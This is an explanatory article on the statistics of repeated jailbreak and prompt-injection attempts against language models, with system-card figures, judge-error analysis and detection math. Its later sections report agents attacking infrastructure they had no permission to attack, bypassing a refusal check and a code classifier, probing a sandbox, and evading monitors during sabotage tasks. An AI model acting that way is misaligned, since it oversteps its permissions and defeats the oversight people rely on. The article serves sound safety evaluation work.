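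A small forecast error on the tested requests is weak evidence that the forecast would be accurate on other requests. Feng and colleagues forecast and measured success on the same 159. If 74% of 159 randomly chosen requests break, the margin of error for the wider collection they came from is about 7 percentage points, several times the average forecast error. To include this uncertainty, a tester can draw 159 requests at random from the 159, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then repeat the whole calculation, including the fit, on the new set. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts forms the interval. Resampling whole requests with all of their attempts is important because resampling individual attempts would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

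Biroli also tested his law by fitting it to a random half of the 400 requests and forecasting the results for the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. With the stricter labels, his law's forecasts of the unbroken share were off by factors of 1.05 to 1.2, and the Beta law's by 1.3 to 1.6. With the more lenient judge on the smaller model, both were off by about a factor of three or more, because one or two hard requests in each half determined the result at large budgets. Adding requests would help more here than adding attempts.

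*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release and then serve billions. For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to up to a thousand times as many queries. Their forecast is for the worst query in a large collection, which matters to an attacker who will accept success on any case, while the beta-binomial forecast is for repeated attempts on each case in a list.

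### How judge errors grow with the number of attempts

All of these calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct, but even rare false alarms add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it marks 63% of unbreakable cases as broken after 1,000 attempts per case and 95% after 3,000.

Missed failures have a milder effect than false alarms. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers halves the measured p, so the measured curve takes about twice as many attempts to reach a given success rate. False alarms set a minimum for the measured p in every case, so the measured curve climbs towards 100% and eventually turns exponential, whatever the system does. An exponential turn in measured data can therefore come from the judge as well as from a weak model or a short list of requests.

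*Escaping Alignment* contains evidence of such a floor. Biroli had people label 500 answers from a run of four million without seeing the verdicts of the two automatic judges. On the 20 hardest requests, people agreed with only 2 of 97 harmful verdicts that the main judge had given on its own. The judge flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests. At that rate, a request has a 76% chance of being counted as broken within 100 attempts, even with almost no real failures. The hardest requests therefore appeared to break on this model mostly because of the judge's errors.

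The stricter judge was right in 79% of its harmful verdicts, but it missed more harmful answers than the main judge. It caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught, compared with 85% for the main judge. Together, the judges may have missed far more harmful answers than they caught. Three of the 96 answers that both had passed were harmful. Scaled up to the whole run, that is about 119,000 missed answers against about 29,000 caught, though an estimate based on three answers is very uncertain.

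In principle, a tester can correct for false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags a share ε of harmless answers in every case, the measured unbroken share after N attempts is the true share multiplied by (1 − ε)^N. Suppose 30% of cases are unbroken after 1,000 attempts and ε is 0.1%. The true unbroken share is then 30% / 0.368, or about 82%. But this correction is very sensitive to ε. The corrected share is 67% if ε is 0.08% and almost 100% if ε is 0.12%. To measure an ε of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 25,000 harmless answers.

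The correction also assumes the same ε in every case. Biroli added a single false-alarm rate to his fit, and the best value for the main judge on this model was about 0.3%. At that rate, the exponential turn would come after about 330 attempts at the latest, but it came at around 110. The judge's real false-alarm rate varied between requests. It was more than four times the fitted rate on the 20 hardest, and the average over all requests was higher still.

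In the Llama 2 test by Nguyen and colleagues, the success rate under the refusal-phrase rule rose from 0% with one answer per request to 100% with a hundred. Under the stricter grading model, it rose only to 50%. A rule that wrongly flagged 5% of answers could produce the refusal-phrase results even if no answer was a real failure. With one answer to each of 50 requests, it would have about an 8% chance of flagging none. With 100 answers to each, it would have a 74% chance of flagging all 50 requests at least once.

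Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong. For attacks that translate the request, they read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the refusal-phrase rule was at fault there. But no judge was consistently stricter across attacks. When an attack wrapped the request in fiction, a trained classifier counted no successes in 150 tests, while the grading model counted 56.

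Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. In Biroli's audit, the proportions imply that the main judge wrongly flagged about 3.9% of harmless answers and the stricter judge about 0.06%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have flagged about 90 harmless answers among the four million. The audit suggests that both flagged about 640. The models on Kohli's panel also tended to be wrong about the same items.

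The most reliable remedy is for people to read the flagged answers in cases that broke only a few times. With 1,000 attempts per case and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an unbreakable case has about one flagged answer, so the reading takes little time. At the 1.4% rate of Biroli's main judge on the hardest requests, it has about 14 flagged answers. A reader can stop at the first harmful answer, because one confirmed success is enough to count the case as broken.

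## Published attack curves and claims of near-certain failure

People outside a company rarely get the complete record of a test. Instead they get a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. For attacks, a card usually gives at most two figures, the success rate of a single attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeded. These are enough to calculate N_eff.

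### N_eff from system cards

The table uses three system cards from 2026: Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. All the attacks are prompt injections. In most of the adaptive tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. In the fixed sets, testers replay unchanged attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, which built on the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

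| Model and setting | Attacks | Budget (N) | Single attempt | Success within N | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 7.9 |
| The same, with safeguards | Adaptive | 200 | 9.7% | 57.1% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Adaptive | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Adaptive | 10 | 3.70% | 8.5% | 2.4 |
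| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Fixed set | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | Fixed set | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | Fixed set | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Larger fixed set | 15 | In a chart only | 8.5% | Unknown |

Except in the second row, the Claude figures are for the model without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. GPT-6 Astra had safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had them, because Gray Swan tested it through the model's public service.

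N_eff is below N in every row where we can calculate it. The 0.2% for Opus 5 could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% before rounding, so its N_eff on the fixed set is between 8 and 14. OpenAI shows GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt rate only as shading in a chart. If Astra's N_eff were between 7 and 11, like those of the other models on the fixed set, its single-attempt rate would be between 0.8% and 1.3%.

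The single-attempt rates in the adaptive rows are averages over many attempts. The computer-use rate is 17.8%, but one attempt on each of that test's 14 scenarios could only give a multiple of 7.1%. If the attacker improves as it goes, the average is higher than its first-attempt success rate, so N_eff comes out lower than it would if we calculated it from the first-attempt rate.

The results are also imprecise because the test had only 14 scenarios. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is 11 of 14 scenarios, with a 95% interval of 49% to 95%, so N_eff could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16. VentureBeat wrote of this test that persistent adversaries breach the defences more than half the time. With safeguards on, that figure is 8 of 14 scenarios, with a 95% interval of 29% to 82%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test used simplified scenarios and an attacker optimised against Claude.

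### Why the values do not rank the models

N_eff measures how much the later attempts added to the first one, so a strong first attempt can lower it. The N_eff column therefore does not rank models by how often they failed. Opus 5 has an N_eff of 70 in coding and Opus 4.6 has an N_eff of 8 in computer use, yet Opus 4.6 failed in more than twice as large a share of scenarios.

Two tests of Opus 4.6 show this on one model. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because Opus 4.5 had resisted every attempt in its earlier computer-use test when using extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the earlier attacker succeeded in 0.29% of single attempts and in 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts, for an N_eff of about 26. The stronger attacker succeeded in 20.0% of single attempts and 85.7% of scenarios,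 for an N_eff of about 9. The stronger attacker's N_eff is lower because it breaks the easy scenarios almost at once and spends the remaining attempts on the hard ones.

Fixed and adaptive tests also differ in what an attacker can try on later attempts. For the fixed set, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. If these are evenly spread across the 28 scenarios, an attacker limited to the set would run out of new attacks after about 40 attempts at a scenario. An adaptive attacker can keep producing new attacks, though they may all develop the same idea. Adaptive tests also differ in design. In the coding test, Shade had learned on the same 40 scenarios but against older models, and Anthropic then transferred the attacker to Opus 5.

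The attempt budgets differ too, and the ratio of N_eff to N usually falls as the budget grows. The same curve could have an N_eff of 2.4 after 10 attempts and 14 after 200.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Both figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark, but OpenAI's version has 1,810 attacks and includes a later round of the contest. Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% therefore exaggerates or understates the difference by an unknown amount.

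Other published figures can't be converted to N_eff. OpenAI reports that the share of indirect injections its models resisted, averaged over all queries, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The success rate of single attempts therefore fell 18-fold, but the average doesn't show whether the remaining successes are spread over many scenarios or concentrated in a few. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four developers in spring 2026 and found no common standard. Anthropic had published success rates for four kinds of task, while OpenAI had published one score for resistance to known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because recent models scored too close to the maximum.

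OpenAI now also scores one jailbreak test by the attacker's budget. A model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a developer publishes a curve of these scores along with the single-attempt rate, readers can calculate N_eff at every budget.

### From 96 attempts to 150 million

No budget in the table exceeds 200 attempts per scenario. Claims of near-certain failure at larger budgets are extrapolations, and they depend heavily on the assumed correlation between attempts.

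The Opus 4.5 curve from the first section (4.7% success at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred) illustrates this. The table gives the number of attempts needed for 99% success under five assumptions. All but the first match the 63.0% success rate at a hundred attempts.

| Assumption | Attempts needed for 99% success |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and p is 4.7% in every case | 96 |
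| The shortfall comes from copies, and about one attempt in five remains distinct | About 460 |
| The unbroken share follows a power law whose exponent keeps rising | About 230,000 |
| The unbroken share follows a power law with a fixed exponent | About 150 million |
| 37% of cases have no flaw | No number is enough |

The fourth figure is calculated from the shares of cases still unbroken after ten and a hundred attempts, 66.4% and 37.0%. Between these points the exponent is log10(66.4 / 37.0), or 0.254. The unbroken share has to fall from 37% to 1%, a factor of 37, and log10(37) is 1.568. Dividing 1.568 by 0.254 gives 6.17 further tenfold increases in the budget, and 100 × 10^6.17 is about 150 million attempts.

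This calculation is only an illustration, because two points determine the exponent and a small error in either changes the answer greatly. If the success rate at a hundred attempts had been 65%, the same method would give 36 million attempts, and if it had been 61%, 770 million.

The exponent probably isn't fixed, either. It was 0.157 between one and ten attempts, and 0.254 between ten and a hundred. If it keeps rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in attempts, as it roughly does when p follows a log-normal distribution, a smooth curve through all three points reaches 99% at about 230,000 attempts. That is still about 2,400 times the figure for independent attempts.

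The starting figures have also changed. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts on the same benchmark, after working with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. The newer figure covers only indirect injections, in which a third party rather than the user plants the instruction, so the drop from 63.0% may reflect the narrower set of attacks as well as the corrections. Either way, the old curve is a weak basis for extrapolating to millions of attempts.

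The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% for competing models on the original benchmark, so for some models the measured curve came close to certainty without extrapolation.

### The argument for near-certain failure

In its strongest form, the argument is that a defender has to stop every attempt because an attacker needs only one success. Training lowers p, the chance that a given attempt succeeds, but an attacker can compensate by raising N, the number of attempts. The attacker can also learn from failures and practise on other models.

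Anthropic accepts part of this argument for its own product. When it released its browser extension with Opus 4.5, it wrote that a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. Anthropic's Opus 5 card adds that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The number of attempts grows with the number of agents that read the page, with no extra work for the attacker.

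A capable AI system can also search for attacks. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human attackers on a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios, and it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. If software finds flaws that people miss, a system that withstood human testers may have a much higher p against an automated attacker.

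Any agent working on a difficult task may come across a restriction and search for a way around it, even if nobody built it as an attacker. OpenAI tested this with some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking skill. It planted an easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke such behaviour and ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards, so these figures don't show how often it would happen in ordinary work.

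The argument, whether about attackers or AI systems, assumes that a flaw is within reach, that the searcher makes many distinct tries, and that nothing stops the search.

Repeated attempts succeed only if there is a flaw within their reach. Anthropic describes an early version of Opus 5 that tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent this. It used a method similar to one that had worked for another Claude model in some training environments, but the request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness. Repeating the request a million times would have made no difference, although a different method might have worked. A flaw can also exist but take more attempts to find than anyone will make.

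In another OpenAI test, a second model had just refused to let an agent take an action. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and in the overwhelming majority of those it tried a similar command again. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in how the check was set up. Most of its retries were therefore near-copies, which count as few independent attempts. But a capable system can also search intelligently. When a classifier wrongly blocked some code from an early version of Opus 5, the model ran the classifier itself, worked out what had triggered it and found a way around it. Attempts to evade classifiers or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. A rate of 0.01% would still mean about 100 attempts per million completions.

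**No limit and no detection.** The third premise matters more than it may seem. Suppose that p is 0.1% on a case and that each failed attempt gets the attacker locked out with probability d. Each attempt then ends the search with a success (probability p) or with a lockout (probability (1 − p) × d), or the search goes on. The probability that success comes first is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If d, the chance that the system detects a failed attempt, is zero, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 50% if d is 0.1%, and to 9% if d is 1%.

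An attacker can get around a lockout by opening new accounts. With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, an attacker with 50 accounts has a 99% chance of success. Lockouts also do little to stop someone who plants text on web pages and never logs in. Anthropic nevertheless argues that real attackers face more difficulty than the ones in its tests, because they don't know the details of the target system and each repeated attempt increases their risk of detection.

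When an agent searches for ways around restrictions, the developer controls the environment and can stop the work. OpenAI monitors all internal use of tools by its Astra models with a system that alerts people who can intervene. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. If the attempts most likely to succeed are also the hardest to detect, d is lowest for those attempts, and using an average d in the formula overstates the protection.

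### "Never fully solved" and falling success rates

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier wrote in July 2026 that prevention is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader commented on his post that the paper behind the impossibility claim deals with jailbreaks, not injections. The reader found it plausible that current models will always confuse trusted and untrusted text to some degree, because they process both in a single stream, but thought that other architectures might not.

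The rates in the 2026 cards fell quickly. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and on OpenAI's larger set from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Adaptive attackers also did worse. Shade broke 23 of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5. In the browser test without safeguards, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 of 129 to 11. The 0% given in an earlier section for Opus 5 on that test was with auto mode on.

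There is good reason not to extrapolate these falls to zero, because developers replace a test with a harder one when a model does very well on it. Anthropic has retired the benchmark that produced the Opus 4.5 curve because recent Claude models were near the top of it. On the earlier computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0%, but the stronger attacker then succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

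Attack success rates can fall even if prompt injection has no general solution, because a successful injection can exist without a particular attacker finding it within 15 attempts, or within 15,000. The measured rates show that, on these tests, the best models no longer fail almost certainly within a small number of attempts. They don't show the same for large numbers of attempts, because reducing the per-attempt success rate p from 0.5% to 0.2% only means that an attacker making independent attempts needs 2.5 times as many. The rates also don't translate directly into the risk of a real attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

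### Why correlation does not reduce the total harm

Correlation between attempts lowers the chance of at least one success, but it does not reduce the expected number of successes. N attempts that each succeed with probability p produce N × p successes on average, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are not independent.

A set of 1,000 attempts with p = 0.1% could be fully independent, or it could consist of ten blocks of 100 identical attempts, with all the attempts in a block succeeding or failing together.

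| | Independent attempts | Ten blocks of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 63% | 1.0% |
| Average number of successes, if there are any | 1.6 | About 100 |
| Standard deviation of the number | 1.0 | 10 |

Whether the blocks are better or worse for the defender depends on how harm adds up. If an attacker wants to steal one password, the first success does all the damage, and blocks are about 63 times safer. If each success costs one customer $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 with or without blocks. Blocks are more dangerous if simultaneous failures make each other worse, for example because a company can deal with one compromised account a day but not a hundred. When harm grows with the square of the number of successes, expected harm is about 50 times higher with blocks (about 101 compared with 2).

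Blocks also make a test less informative. A developer who runs these 1,000 attempts before release has a 37% chance of seeing no failures if the attempts are independent and a 99% chance if they come in blocks. With blocks, the developer may see no failures in testing and then a hundred at once after release.

Many copies of one model running at once behave more like the blocks. Each copy has the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so an input that works against one copy will often work against the others. Sampling and differences between products mean the copies don't behave identically, but an attacker who finds a text that works needs only to put it where many agents will read it. Running different models in parallel would help somewhat, though attacks that beat the strongest model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest often beat the others too.

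In the computer-use test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 15 times in 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 successes were bunched in one of the 14 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have broken about nine scenarios. Suppose 1,000 customers were divided evenly among these 14 tasks and each met one attack of this kind. About five would suffer a successful attack, all of them among the 71 or so doing the vulnerable task. Customers doing any other task would see no successful attacks, while an attacker who knew about the weak task would succeed about once in 13 attempts.

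Shared weights also mean that any improvement or decline in resistance to attacks reaches every copy of a model. TechRepublic reports that one attack technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks in training. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's coding test. Every coding agent that moved to Opus 4.8 without other safeguards therefore became less resistant too.
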